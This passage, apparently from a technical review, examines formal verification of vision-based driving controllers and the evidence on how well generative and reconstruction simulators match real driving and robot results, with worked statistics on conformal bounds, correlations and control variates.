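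*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latents, so its network turns each state into exactly one image. Training penalises wrong pixels and any difference between the controller's responses to the generated and true images. Removing the latents makes the bounds much tighter, but the proof covers no variation in lighting or weather.

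Akinwande and colleagues kept the variation but made the latent in their colour model a physical quantity, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The program allows any height at every step, so the proof covers even large jumps in the sun's height between two frames. The training images came from one town in CARLA, and only the sun varied between drives, so the proof does not cover rain, fog or other streets. The network has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute.

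Some researchers avoid learned surrogates. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometry to compute how the image changes with the state, and can rigorously bound that calculation. This works if the important parts of the scene, such as lane markings, have simple shapes. A busy street has too many objects that nobody can describe this way.

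### Results for emergency braking

| Surrogate and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grayscale version, the new procedure decided all 10,000 cells. The backward analysis alone settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe ones. The work took the equivalent of 43 days on one of NVIDIA's H100 processors, nearly all of it on cells that the earlier method had left open. (The 374 hours are only a rough comparison, because Cai and colleagues' appendix gives that figure for the controller that acts ten times a second.)

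On the colour version, the procedure decided 82% of the cells. It had started on only three of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Nobody had previously published a result for this version at 20 steps a second. Cai and colleagues' colour GAN, with 3.9 million parameters, produces a verification problem too large for the processor's memory.

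The complete proof thus uses the less realistic images. Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate's images with CARLA images that their own models had not trained on. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The grayscale GAN scored 0.449, the colour GAN 0.489 and their own colour model 0.823. The new model had an advantage because it trained on drives from the same town and received the true height of the sun. The GANs' training images are unpublished and may have looked different. For the aircraft, where the new and old models learned from the same collection of images, the gap was much smaller (0.904 against 0.855).

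The colour result also required a different perception network. The original benchmark uses attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of an image but which verification programs handle poorly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention network with a simpler convolutional one. In ten GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network misjudged the distance by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to choose the less accurate network.

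The number of cells proved safe also overstates what the proof shows about perception. In the equations, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² even with the brake off, far more than many real cars do when coasting. From 15 m/s, the simulated car stops without braking in about 45 m. Repeating this calculation for every speed shows that about 3,800 of the 10,000 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes. In about 3,300 others, some starting states are too close to the obstacle for even immediate full braking to prevent a crash. The images can affect the verdict only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

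The method is also hard to extend to more complicated situations because, with 100 divisions per variable, each new variable multiplies the number of cells by 100. Adding the car's sideways position, its heading and the obstacle's speed would give ten billion cells, which would take about a billion GPU-hours if each cell took as long as in the grayscale case. Better splitting helps only partly. In a later version of their paper, Geng and colleagues verified a braking system with four variables, including brake strength. Their best method left 56% of the starting set undecided, though they allowed it only 800 seconds.

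### What exactly is proved

For a cell that Akinwande and colleagues verified with the colour model, the theorem is that a car starting anywhere in the cell stops within 11.9 seconds, before its distance to the obstacle reaches zero. The sun may stand at any height at each step, but the images must come from this particular network and the car must move by the two equations.

This statement covers only the simulated car, whose equations omit tyre grip, slope and brake delay. Braking at 7.93 m/s² requires dry asphalt and stops the car from 15 m/s in about 14.2 m. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the car would need about 23 m. A better vehicle model would correct this part of the problem, but its extra variables would make the proof require more computation.

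The images are further from reality because they imitate frames from CARLA, so even a perfect surrogate would only reproduce another simulator. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They also don't claim that the proof holds despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. This weakness is small compared with the others, but it would still count as a gap in a mathematical proof.

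### Two kinds of error

Because the program over-approximates, it may fail to prove that a safe car is safe, but it won't certify a car that crashes in the model. If a cell stays undecided, the developer knows that the computing time spent on it produced no proof.

Model error can make the result too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the program does not detect it. Suppose the program proves that the car stops in time from 15 m/s when the obstacle is 16 m away. On a real road, glare from a low sun hides the obstacle for 0.3 seconds in a way that the surrogate never generates. The car travels 4.5 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 18.7 m in total and hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). The proof is still correct for the images it covered, but they did not include the real one.

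A poor surrogate can even make a proof easier. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained had mode collapse, a common GAN fault, and produced only images of the runway between the dashes of the centre line. A proof with that generator would have had fewer images to cover and would have missed the sections where the dashes are visible. They noticed the fault and used a different generator.

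### Enlarging the sets to cover model error

If engineers could put a firm limit on the surrogate's error, they could enlarge the sets by that limit and run the verification again. This would turn the model error into over-approximation, which is harmless. They could do this at several places in the loop.

The most direct way to extend the proof to real images is to bound how much they differ from generated ones. Suppose that for every state, each real image differs from some generated one by at most ε in every pixel. If the proof still succeeds after the engineer widens each pixel's range by ε in both directions, it also covers the real images. Katz and colleagues computed something close to ε by finding, for every training image, the nearest image the generator could produce. This is a good way to compare generators, but it gives distances only for the training images, whereas ε has to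 hold for every image the camera might record.

The allowance would also have to be large. The colour model's typical pixel error is 0.12 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is an average over CARLA frames, so the maximum is higher, and real frames would probably differ more. Pixel ranges that wide may well include images in which the obstacle fades into the road, and then no controller could pass the check.

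Engineers could instead limit how much image errors delay braking. If they knew the delay never exceeded 0.3 seconds, they could add it to the equations. At 15 m/s, the calculated stopping distance would then rise from 14.2 m to 18.7 m. The proof would still hold for a start at 20 m, with 1.3 m to spare, but would correctly fail for the start at 16 m.

A third possibility is to bound how far the real car's state can stray from the simulated one, and to enlarge the reachable set by that distance at every step. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) describes a related technique in which engineers choose the smallest uncertainty that makes the model's reachable set contain every measurement from past drives. The next drive may still fall outside that set.

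All of these need a limit on the error. No one can derive that limit for a real camera from first principles, so researchers have to estimate it from data.

### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a collection of past errors into a bound on the next one. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Geng and colleagues use it as follows:

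1. They draw k starting states at random and run both the real system and the surrogate system from each.
2. For each pair of runs, they record the largest distance between the two states at any time.
3. They sort these k errors and pick the one at position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of failure.
4. They enlarge the reachable set by that error.

With 99 pairs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the next drive is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, as in the rank test for predicted futures, so it has a 95% chance of being within the bound.

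Enlarging the sets can greatly reduce the share of safe cells that the method confirms. Geng and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems, in one of which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Before they enlarged the sets, the method confirmed 85% of the cells from which the pole really stayed within 12 degrees of vertical. Afterwards it confirmed only 13%. The bound was 0.093, which for an angle in radians is 5.3 degrees, so the enlargement took up nearly half of the permitted tilt. On the other two problems, the share fell from 96% to 94% and from 93% to 65%.

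The "real" system in the experiment was a computer animation, so the experiment didn't test the step to a physical camera. The program also enlarged only the final set, which is enough to show that the pole ends up in the right place, but an engineer would have to enlarge the set at every step to rule out a collision. The later version of the paper describes its proofs as valid only for the surrogate system and leaves the transfer to future work.

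Even a correct conformal bound gives a weaker guarantee than the proof it is added to. The pole problem had 3,600 starting cells, and the 95% guarantee applies to starts drawn from all of them together. If the starts are spread evenly, the system could exceed the bound every time in 180 cells and the guarantee would still be true. For a car, those cells might be the ones with the highest speeds. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future drive with the stated probability but may be far from the full reachable set, so it can't show that no failure exists.

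The 95% is also an average over all the collections of drives the engineer might have gathered, and an unlucky collection gives a bound that is too small. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen level of confidence for the bound the engineer actually computed. The difference matters for small collections. If the engineer uses the largest error as the bound, 19 drives are enough for a 95% guarantee on average, but the engineer needs at least 90 to be 99% sure that the bound covers 95% of future drives.

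Road safety requires much smaller failure rates. For a bound that fails at most once in a million drives, the formula needs at least 999,999 pairs of real and simulated drives. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list and the bound is infinite.

### Why a new city or a new policy can break the bound

The rank argument assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next drive is as likely to produce any given error as each of the earlier ones. This holds if all the drives are independent draws from the same traffic with the same policy, but not if the next drive differs systematically from the others.

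Suppose a developer collects the paired drives in Phoenix and then sends the cars to Boston. Snow, narrow streets and unfamiliar road markings may make the surrogate's errors larger there, so the error on a Boston drive would be more likely to rank near the top. The 95% figure no longer applies, however many drives the developer recorded in Phoenix.

One repair is to assume a limit on the statistical distance between the old and new distributions. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this for a robot whose errors engineers measured in a detailed simulator before deploying it in a laboratory. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) does the same for the gap between simulation and reality. One simple measure of distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If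 that difference is at most 3 percentage points, a 98% bound from the old data is still a 95% bound under the new conditions. If it could be more than 5 points, no finite bound from the old data guarantees 95%. The developer can't determine this limit from the old data alone, because it also depends on the new city.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, argue that a guarantee for one environment isn't meaningful in another until someone checks the model against data from the new one. Their method uses data from the old environment to estimate a range for how often the perception system makes each error in each state, then computes the highest chance of failure that these ranges allow. Engineers then collect drives in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within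 the ranges. The result combines this probability with the limit on failure. For example, engineers can be 90% confident that the car stops in time on at least 99% of drives.

Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over all states, because states with few fresh observations have low confidence and would drag down the overall result. This is the weak point, since up to half of the states can have lower confidence than the reported figure. A median could hide a problem in the last second before a crash, which is rare in driving data and is when a perception error does most harm. The paper's theorem covers the strictest version, which uses the worst state instead of the median. They tried the method on an artificial task and a simulated car on a hill, not on road traffic.

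A new version of the driving policy can break exchangeability even in the same city. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. If the new policy accelerates instead, the pedestrian may wait or run, so recordings made with the slow car no longer show how pedestrians will behave. Developers test simulators mainly to evaluate new policies, so this problem can arise with every update. Collecting new data doesn't fully solve it, because the new data lead to a new safety margin, which changes the policy again.

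Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the driving policy in small steps so that an error bound measured under the old policy can be extended to the new one. They assume that if the car's commands change by at most some amount, the pedestrian's path changes by at most β times that amount. Suppose the measured bound on the error in the pedestrian's predicted position is 0.8 m under the old policy, β is 0.5 m for each m/s² of acceleration, and the new policy differs by up to 1 m/s². The bound for the new policy is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 m. The developer drives with the new policy, measures the error again, and repeats. In simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter, the guarantees held from one update to the next.

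Nobody knows β for real pedestrians, and a useful value may not exist. A slight difference in the car's speed can change whether a person decides to cross, as with the policy at the amber light, and a β large enough to allow for that would require a safety margin wider than the road.

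## How well simulated results have matched real driving

Any direct check of a simulator against the road, including a conformal error bound, requires pairs of real and simulated drives. Comparing two simulators, such as OmniDreams and NuRec, cannot replace these pairs because both simulators could agree and be wrong. Developers have published few comparisons with real vehicles. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), who heads the Canadian self-driving truck company Waabi, complains that the industry has largely neglected to measure how realistic its simulators are.

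### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose version A of a driving policy crashes in 10 out of 1,000 real scenes and version B in 20. A simulator can agree with the road in four ways, listed here from the weakest support for a safety claim to the strongest:

1. The versions rank in the same order. If the simulator shows 100 crashes for A and 200 for B, the developer can still pick the safer version, but both crash rates are ten times too high.
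2. The event rates match. The simulator shows 10 crashes for A and 20 for B, though perhaps only because missed and false crashes cancel out, as in the Vista example. The developer can state a crash rate, but only for similar policies in similar traffic.
3. The car follows the same path in a paired run, in which the same software drives the same scene on the road and in simulation. Errors in different scenes can't cancel out here.
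4. The car fails in the same scenes and in the same way. The developer can then trust individual simulated crashes as well as the crash rate.

Urtasun considers paired runs the best test, and gives an example of why matching event rates aren't enough. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road. But in simulation it could be braking for pedestrians who aren't there, and on the road for scraps of tyre that it mistakes for obstacles. Fixing the problem found in simulation would then not stop the truck from braking for tyre scraps.

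If the two paths in a paired run matched exactly, the crashes would match too. In practice they match only roughly, so a near miss on the road may still be a crash in simulation. Paired drives also rarely contain a crash. By Urtasun's figures, human drivers have a life-threatening accident about once every 10 million miles. Ten thousand paired drives of 20 seconds each at 60 mph cover about 3,300 miles, so at that rate the chance that they include such an accident is about 1 in 3,000. Close agreement on those drives would show that the car behaves similarly in ordinary traffic. (Paired drives have another use, because they allow developers to combine simulated and real results in one estimate.)

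Researchers often hold simulators to a weaker standard than matching real success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), on world models for testing robots, says that a simulator should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks. But the paper's main measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which can be high even when the simulated rates are wrong.

### Xiaomi's six policy versions

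*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compares a generative driving world model with road tests. Xiaomi developed the simulator and the driving policy, and ran the comparison itself. It tested six versions of the policy in closed-loop simulation and in real vehicles, and gives results for two kinds of dangerous behaviour as examples. The Pearson correlation between the simulated and real results was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 (all on a falling line) to 1 (all on a rising line).

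Xiaomi doesn't explain why the correlations are negative, but it says the rankings match, so the two scales probably run in opposite directions. For example, the simulator might give a score for which higher is better, while the road tests counted dangerous events. If both tests had counted dangerous events, a negative correlation would mean that versions with more events in simulation tended to have fewer on the road.

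Xiaomi also doesn't say how it gathered the road data, including how far each version drove, whether all six used the same routes, or who decided that a lane change was hazardous. If one version drove mainly on motorways and another in city centres, the road results would partly reflect the routes.

Six points also leave a great deal of uncertainty. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r is to convert its magnitude to

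z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. For r = 0.88, z is 1.376. With six points the standard error is 0.577, so the interval for z runs from 1.376 − 1.96 × 0.577 to 1.376 + 1.96 × 0.577, or 0.244 to 2.507. Converting these limits back gives a correlation with a magnitude between 0.24 and 0.99. The same calculation for late braking gives 0.09 to 0.98. Xiaomi's simulator could thus be an excellent guide to road results or a very poor one. If the correlation stayed at 0.88, Xiaomi would need about 53 versions to raise the lower limit to 0.8.

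The formula also assumes that the versions are independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution, but successive versions of one policy are not independent because each usually builds on the last.

The simulated and real rankings of the six versions matched, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if all 720 possible orders were equally likely. Developers generally try to improve each version, and if they succeeded, almost any sensible test would rank the versions by release date. The match would be stronger evidence if some versions had driven worse than the ones before them.

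Xiaomi couldn't infer the crash rate even from a perfect correlation. If the simulator showed five times as many late-braking events as the road for every version, the correlation would be perfect even though every rate was wrong. Late braking and hazardous lane changes also aren't crashes, and a version that brakes late less often may still crash more often for other reasons. The comparison supports using the simulator to decide which version to road-test first. Xiaomi concludes that its simulator is "highly reproducible", but reproducible results can still be inaccurate.

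Xiaomi also trained a policy inside the simulator and tested it on 1,000 scenes. The policy collided in about 4 of them (0.4%), compared with about 12 (1.2%) and 14 (1.4%) for two existing policies. However, the new policy was trained in the same world model used to test it, so part of the improvement may come from adapting to the simulator's peculiarities. Xiaomi reports no road tests of this policy.

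### Plans made from real and simulated images

*Beyond the Benchmark*, from Toyota's North American research division and the University of North Texas, is about preparing publicly released driving models for real vehicles. The researchers tested complete driving behaviour in NVIDIA's generative simulator, OmniDreams. To check how the simulator's images affect the planner, they also gave it real camera frames and the simulator's versions of the same frames, then compared the resulting plans. The car's planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the go-or-stop decision was the same on 99.0% of frames.

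If the whole 0.15 m came from a difference in speed, that difference would be only about 0.04 m/s. In the same paper, one version of the planner consistently planned to drive 0.70 m/s faster than its current speed and caused collisions in 12.2% of the simulated events, compared with 4.4% for the original version, which had an offset of 0.18 m/s. Other differences between the versions may have contributed to the extra collisions, but the image error is small compared with these offsets.

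The 99.0% agreement rate is less reassuring because the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or seven or eight times in a four-second event. If disagreements were spread evenly and independently, about 7% of events would contain at least one, but they probably cluster around close decisions, such as whether to stop at an amber light. The median also doesn't show how large the biggest differences were.

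Each comparison started from a real frame, so the test did not measure compounding errors. It also covered only one 51-minute city-centre drive of 13.2 km.

The paper reports no closed-loop road results. Its main result is that retraining raised the planner's success rate from 82.2% to 95.2% in 90 simulated events of four seconds each. The original planner had failed in open loop in half of these events, and the other half were similar scenes in which it hadn't, so the success rates don't describe ordinary driving. The researchers did use real recordings to improve how well a detector recognises vehicles through new cameras. They run one of those improvements on their own vehicle but don't report how the vehicle drives with it.

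### Paired drives

Engineers were pairing real and simulated tests before generative world models were good enough for the job. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, compared Volvo's own hand-built simulator with a test track. "Software-in-the-loop" means that the car's actual driving software runs inside the simulation. They chose three situations:

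- The car approaches a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h.
- A slower vehicle cuts in ahead at 20 km/h while the car is travelling at 30 km/h.
- The car follows another vehicle round a bend at 55 km/h, and that vehicle changes lanes, revealing a stationary obstacle.

They ran each test five times on the track and kept the successful runs. Most correlations between simulated and real measurements were above 0.9, but the errors varied much more. This table gives the typical difference between simulation and track as a percentage of the typical real value, from the best run to the worst:

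| | Distance to the vehicle or obstacle | Car's speed | Acceleration along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 5–17% | 4–5% | 15–19% |
| Vehicle cuts in | 13–17% | 2–3% | 21–23% |
| Lane change reveals an obstacle | 8–44% | 4–9% | 21–37% |

In one run with the hidden obstacle, the simulated and real distances to the obstacle had a correlation of 0.94 but an error of 26%. The correlation can be high despite the error because it ignores any constant difference. If the simulated car were always exactly 3 m closer to the obstacle than the real one, the correlation would be 1, even if the real car stopped 2 m short and the simulated one hit the obstacle. A high correlation is also easy to achieve because, when a car brakes, its speed and its distance to the obstacle both fall in any reasonable simulation.

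The comparison also didn't test much of what a driving world model has to get right. The simulator produced no camera images and reported the positions of visible objects directly. Before the comparison, Fei and colleagues set the range of its idealised sensors to match the distance at which the real car had detected the obstacle. The comparison therefore fairly tests whether the software and vehicle respond similarly in simulation and on the road once they detect an obstacle, but not whether the simulator predicts when they will detect it.

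Waabi applies paired testing to public roads, with its own simulator and its own trucks. Its simulator, Waabi World, is mainly reconstruction-based. It starts from a detailed copy of a recorded drive, including the traffic, weather and lighting, and the same software release that drove the real truck then drives the simulated one for tens of seconds. Other simulated road users can react to it. Waabi compares the two paths and calculates

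realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The average score was 99.7%. Urtasun shows five examples, which scored between 99.0% and 99.8%. In these, the truck changes lanes for a vehicle on the hard shoulder, takes an exit, makes room for merging traffic or overtakes a slow truck.

The score is hard to translate into metres because Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, a score of 99.7% for 20 seconds at 100 km/h means an average difference of about 1.7 m, almost half a lane if it were all sideways.

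The result is not the "irrefutable evidence" Urtasun calls it that the simulator reproduces real driving. Waabi gives neither the number of pairs nor the spread of the scores, and an average can hide a few very poor scores. None of the five examples is an emergency. The method is sound, though, and Urtasun points out that it would work just as well for a simulator that generates its images. Such a simulator would start from the same few seconds of recording but would have to predict the rest of the traffic without a reconstruction.

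*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested how much a simulator's images matter. The researchers ran the same driving system three times each in a real car, in a conventional simulator, and in the same simulator with images from a Gaussian-splat reconstruction of the real street. The system failed every run in the conventional simulator. With the reconstructed images, it completed every run, and its path was closer to the real car's.

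A tester using the conventional simulator would thus have rejected a system for failures that the simulator's artificial images probably caused. But three runs of one scenario give little evidence of how reliable the improved version is. With no failures in three runs, the true failure rate in that simulator could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The researchers call the results preliminary.

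### A steering policy from a world model on public roads

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a steering policy in a generative world model and used it in real cars on the road. They work at comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. For comparison, they trained a second policy in a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint. Both policies only steer, while a separate cruise control handles the speed and a human driver supervises.

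The company collected data from 500 users over about two months:

| Policy trained in | Trips | Share of distance with the system on | Share of time with the system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative world model | 40,026 | 52.5% | 29.9% |
| Simulator that shifts recorded images | 47,047 | 48.1% | 27.6% |

The table shows that people were willing to use a policy that had learned to steer in a world model, but not that the policy was safe. Drivers could take over at any time, and Goff and colleagues give no figures for crashes or interventions. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. The first row implies that cars averaged about 2.6 times their speed with the system off when it was on, so people probably used it mostly on fast roads, where steering is often simpler.

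Goff and colleagues also tested the policies in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator. Both policies passed all 24 lane-keeping tests. In the lane-change tests, the policy from the world model passed 19 out of 20 and the other passed all 20. The world-model policy did slightly better in road use, but both differences are too small to support much of a conclusion about the simulator.

A third policy, which had learned only from recordings, passed just 5 of the lane-keeping tests and 8 of the lane changes. The paper contains no road data for this policy. If it had also steered badly on real roads, that would have been much better evidence that MetaDrive's results transfer.

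A simulator can be good enough for training without being good enough for testing. When Goff and colleagues commanded their world model to move the car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller movement. The policy still learned to steer, partly because training also varied the simulated car's behaviour with effects such as steering delay and wind. Testing requires more accuracy, because an error like this may change whether the simulated car crashes.

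This world model also receives images from later in the recorded drive and generates video that leads towards them. This helps teach a policy to return to its lane, because the human driver reached those later positions safely. In a safety test, using the later images could hide a failure, as HorizonDrive's recovery training might.

### Closer comparisons with robots

Researchers can compare simulated and real results more directly for robot arms than for driving, because they can put a cup back in the same place and repeat the attempt. Robot arms also fail often enough that a few dozen attempts give a useful success rate.

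*WorldGym* (2025) lets robot policies act inside a generative video model, and an AI model judges from the video whether they succeed. In one experiment, the researchers added random noise to a policy's actions and compared its success rates in the video model with those in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. The noisy policies' success rates were much too high in the video model, but the least noisy policy still ranked highest. The researchers suspect that the video model is more likely to show a false success when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

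*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses WorldGym's method to test five world models against the real success rates of three policies on 17 tasks. It also checks its AI judge against human labels for 48 real attempts, half of them successes. The judge counted six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other errors. At that error rate, a policy that succeeds in 40% of attempts would appear to succeed in 55%, even if the simulated videos were perfect. Any driving test that relies on an AI model to spot collisions in video needs a similar check.

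Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, used human judges instead. They work at Runway, an AI video company, and tested its own generative model. Eight robot policies made 1,450 attempts at tabletop tasks in simulation, choosing their actions in response to the generated images. About ten people rated the progress in each video. The policies' average simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.95. The simulated scores placed the best and worst policies correctly but swapped some of the six in between, whose real scores were similar. Chen and colleagues say they tested how the policies ranked, not their absolute success rates.

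An even higher correlation, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compares six policies over 90 real sessions each. But this test was easier. The world model received the full sequence of actions from each session and only had to predict what they would do, so errors in its images couldn't affect the policy's choices. Applying the interval formula to these studies and to Xiaomi's gives:

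| Comparison | Policies | Closed loop | Correlation (magnitude) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, robot arm | 8 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.74–0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | No | 0.98 | 0.85–1.00 |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, hazardous lane changes | 6 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.24–0.99 |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, late braking | 6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.09–0.98 |

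A good result for one world model doesn't validate others. *ProWorld* (2026) compares three generative models on 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation between simulated results and real success rates was 0.95 for the paper's own model, but only 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

ProWorld also reports the best-fit line for its results, which puts the simulated success rate at about 0.82x + 10.5% when the real rate is x%. A policy that always fails would therefore appear to succeed about 11% of the time. A policy that really fails in 1% of attempts would appear to fail in about 8%, if the line still holds there. A correlation of 0.95 can thus accompany a simulated failure rate about eight times the real one. Training on failures brought the line closer to the real success rates. Without it, a policy that always fails would have appeared to succeed about 18% of the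 time.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also finds that simulated tasks are too easy. Three policies made more progress on average in both world models tested than on the real robot. Each policy had only five real attempts at each task, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction fits the bias towards success in other robot models.

A world model can also reproduce the correct success rate while getting the types of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests seven world models by comparing how often each type of failure occurs. In one example, a robot drops a cloth in the reference test but grasps the basket in the world model's version. Both attempts count as failures, so comparing success rates would miss the difference. The benchmark found differences of this kind that were hidden in the overall outcomes. A driving test could also compare failure types, for example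 by checking whether a car that hit a cyclist in simulation had failed to detect the cyclist or had braked too late.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use a world model to monitor a two-armed robot and raise an alarm when the model's predictions become very uncertain. This doesn't test whether simulated success rates are accurate. A similar alarm might warn a driving tester that a rollout has reached an unfamiliar situation, but it would miss any case where the model was confident and wrong.

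### Why the robot results may not carry over to traffic

Robot researchers can measure real failure rates because failures are common. If a robot succeeds about half the time, roughly 96 attempts are enough to estimate its success rate to within 10 percentage points. If life-threatening accidents happen once per 10 million miles, a developer would need about 100 million miles of driving to observe ten. Evidence that a simulator can distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish one crash per 10 million miles from two.

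A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies differ widely, as robot policies often do. Suppose a simulator's success rates are typically wrong by 5 percentage points. If the policies' real success rates typically vary by 20 points around their average, the correlation will be about 0.97. If they vary by only 2 points, as successive versions of a mature driving policy might, the correlation will be about 0.37. It drops because the differences between policies are now smaller than the simulator's errors, even though the simulator is as accurate as before.

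Most of these robots also work alone, handling objects such as cups that don't react to them. On the road, other drivers may speed up, yield or swerve in response to the tested car, and none of the tabletop comparisons tests whether a model predicts such reactions. Real traffic is also harder to repeat. A researcher can reset a table in a minute but can't exactly recreate the traffic at a busy junction. Developers can repeat a scene on a closed track with dummies, as Volvo did, but the dummies follow a script.

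Finally, agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Xiaomi's six versions all came from one company's policy, so their ranking is weak evidence of how the simulator would rate a policy with a different design.

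## How simulated and real test drives can be combined

A developer can simulate millions of drives, but running more of them doesn't remove the bias caused by the simulator's errors. Real drives don't have this bias, provided they are a fair sample of the traffic the car will face, but they are expensive, and an average over a few hundred of them is imprecise. A standard statistical method called control variates uses simulated drives to reduce the random error in the real average, without treating any simulated result as a real one.

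### Correcting a small sample of real drives

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to cars and robots. It works as follows:

1. Engineers drive n real scenes and record a score F for each, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle.
2. They simulate the same n scenes with the same policy and record the simulated score G.
3. They simulate k more scenes from the same kind of traffic. These can come from old recordings, because the tested policy doesn't have to drive them on the road.
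4. From the pairs, they estimate β, the average change in the real score when the simulated score rises by one.
5. They correct the real average:

corrected average = F̄ − β(Ḡ_pairs − Ḡ_extra)

Suppose the smallest gap averages 9 m in 100 real drives and 11 m in their simulated copies. In 10,000 extra simulated drives it averages 10 m. The 100 scenes therefore had more room than usual, by about a metre in the simulator. If β is 0.8, the corrected average is 9 − 0.8 × (11 − 10) = 8.2 m. The simulator overestimated the gaps by 2 m in the paired scenes, but this doesn't distort the result, because the same bias is in both simulated averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This holds for any simulator, however poor, as long as both sets of scenes come from the traffic in question. (Estimating β from the same pairs adds a small bias, which engineers can avoid by using separate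 data.)

The quality of the simulator determines how much the correction helps. For a given β, the variance of the corrected average is

(1/n)[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (1/k) β² Var(G)

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value, β = k/(n + k) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G). With that value, the variance becomes

Var(F) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + k)]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. The part of the real score that the simulator can't predict averages out over only the n real drives. The part it can predict averages out over all n + k scenes. If k is very large, the second term disappears, and the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the plain real average, Var(F)/n.

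| Correlation ρ | Largest possible cut in variance | Real drives needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.91 | 83% | 172 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 20 |

A correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real results reduces the number of real drives the developer needs by only a quarter. Reducing it to about a sixth requires a correlation of 0.91. These correlations are across individual drives by one policy, so Xiaomi's figures, which compare averages for six policy versions, can't be used to estimate the reduction.

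The best mix of real and simulated drives depends on their relative cost and on ρ. If a real drive costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, Luo and colleagues' cost formula gives an optimum of about 20 extra simulated drives per pair at ρ = 0.9 and about five at ρ = 0.5.

### What the method saved in practice

The road experiment used an end-to-end driving policy and an internal reconstruction-based simulator, not a generative world model. Each simulation replayed two seconds of a recorded drive, and the policy then drove for eight seconds in closed loop.

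| Scenes and score | Real drives | Extra simulated drives | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curves, distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curves, distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

The last figure is doubtful, because the variances printed beside it imply a cut of about 92%.

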